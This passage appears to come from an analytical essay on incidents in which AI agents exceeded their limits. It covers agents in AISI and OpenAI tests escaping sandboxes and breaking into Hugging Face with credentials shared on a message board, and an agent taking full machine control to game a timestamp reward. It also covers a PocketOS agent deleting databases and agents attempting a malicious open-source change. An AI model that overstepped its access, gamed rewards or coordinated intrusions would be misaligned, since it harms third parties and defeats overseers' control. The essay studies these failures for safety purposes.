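The set-up alone doesn't easily explain AISI's results. The same evaluation produced unsanctioned actions in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, 3% of Sol's and none of the other models'. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Faulty instructions therefore don't explain every case, though they could contribute to the gap if Mythos 5 happened to receive more of them.

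OpenAI's agents also had clearer limits than AISI's. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. This information often appeared in the model's chains of thought before it acted, which is better evidence than the explanations agents gave after deleting databases.

Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no option to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It calls the incident misaligned behaviour, although in an "outlier scenario".

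ndurner is right that the agents did not invent their own goal. But calling the behaviour reward hacking describes the motive without making the result less serious, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior", which fits well: the agent pursues a request that someone really made, in a way that person would never have accepted.

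It is still unclear how far Mythos 5 treated its targets as real, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. This matters because mistaking a real maintainer for a character in an exercise is a different failure from knowingly deceiving a person. There is less doubt in the Hugging Face case, because at least some of the agents referred to its systems as real and outside their task.

The evidence supports a combination of the two explanations. The behaviour became much less common in OpenAI's experiment when the set-up changed but the model did not, and in AISI's when the model changed but the set-up stayed broadly the same. Calling these incidents misconfigured tests is therefore correct but incomplete, and it makes them sound further from ordinary use than they are. Missing files, wrong passwords and impossible requests are common at work. The PocketOS agent's actions were far simpler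 than the attack on Hugging Face, but it also responded to an obstacle by looking for access that nobody had offered it.

### What each property contributed

Tool access probably made the largest difference. Without internet access, the agents could still have cheated on the tests and damaged the test environment, but they could not have acted on Hugging Face or the open-source project. AISI could have prevented its incident by allowing downloads only from approved sites, and it is now adding finer network controls of this kind.

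The OpenAI case is harder because the agents gained most of their access by breaking through barriers. A list of their tools would have included a way to install packages, but no way to enter another company's servers. OpenAI's own idea of a maximum completed effect, described earlier, would also have given the wrong answer if the people applying it had assumed that the package service worked as intended. For an agent that is good at hacking, a realistic estimate has to include whatever it could reach if a barrier failed.

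Autonomy mattered differently here than in the database accidents, because people had enough time to step in without approving every command, if someone had been watching and had known when to stop the run. A person watching PocketOS's agent would have had seconds to react, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face, and AISI's worst case lasted more than 34 hours. The extra time also gave the agents more opportunity. OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

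Less autonomy might not have been enough, because the staff who investigated on 27 June chose to let the test continue. Better supervision can be effective, as it was when the open-source maintainer refused the malicious change. The maintainer was examining a single proposal, had a public warning about it and could reject it outright.

Non-determinism's role is the least certain. Its clearest effect was to make small tests unreliable, as the AISI figures show. It may also have helped the agents find ways out. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would find one. But those agents also had hundreds of different tasks, and even a deterministic model would have tried different things on each. Neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers compared repeated runs of the same task to separate the effect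 of non-determinism from that of task variety.

Once one agent had found working credentials, the message board let hundreds of others use them, so even a rare discovery could become common. The earlier example of 1,000 companies paying invoices suggested that variation between copies of an agent can stop them all failing together. The message board removed this protection, because agents that had started with different tasks and different results joined the same attack. Communication between agents is not one of the three properties, but it probably explains more of the attack's size than non-determinism does.
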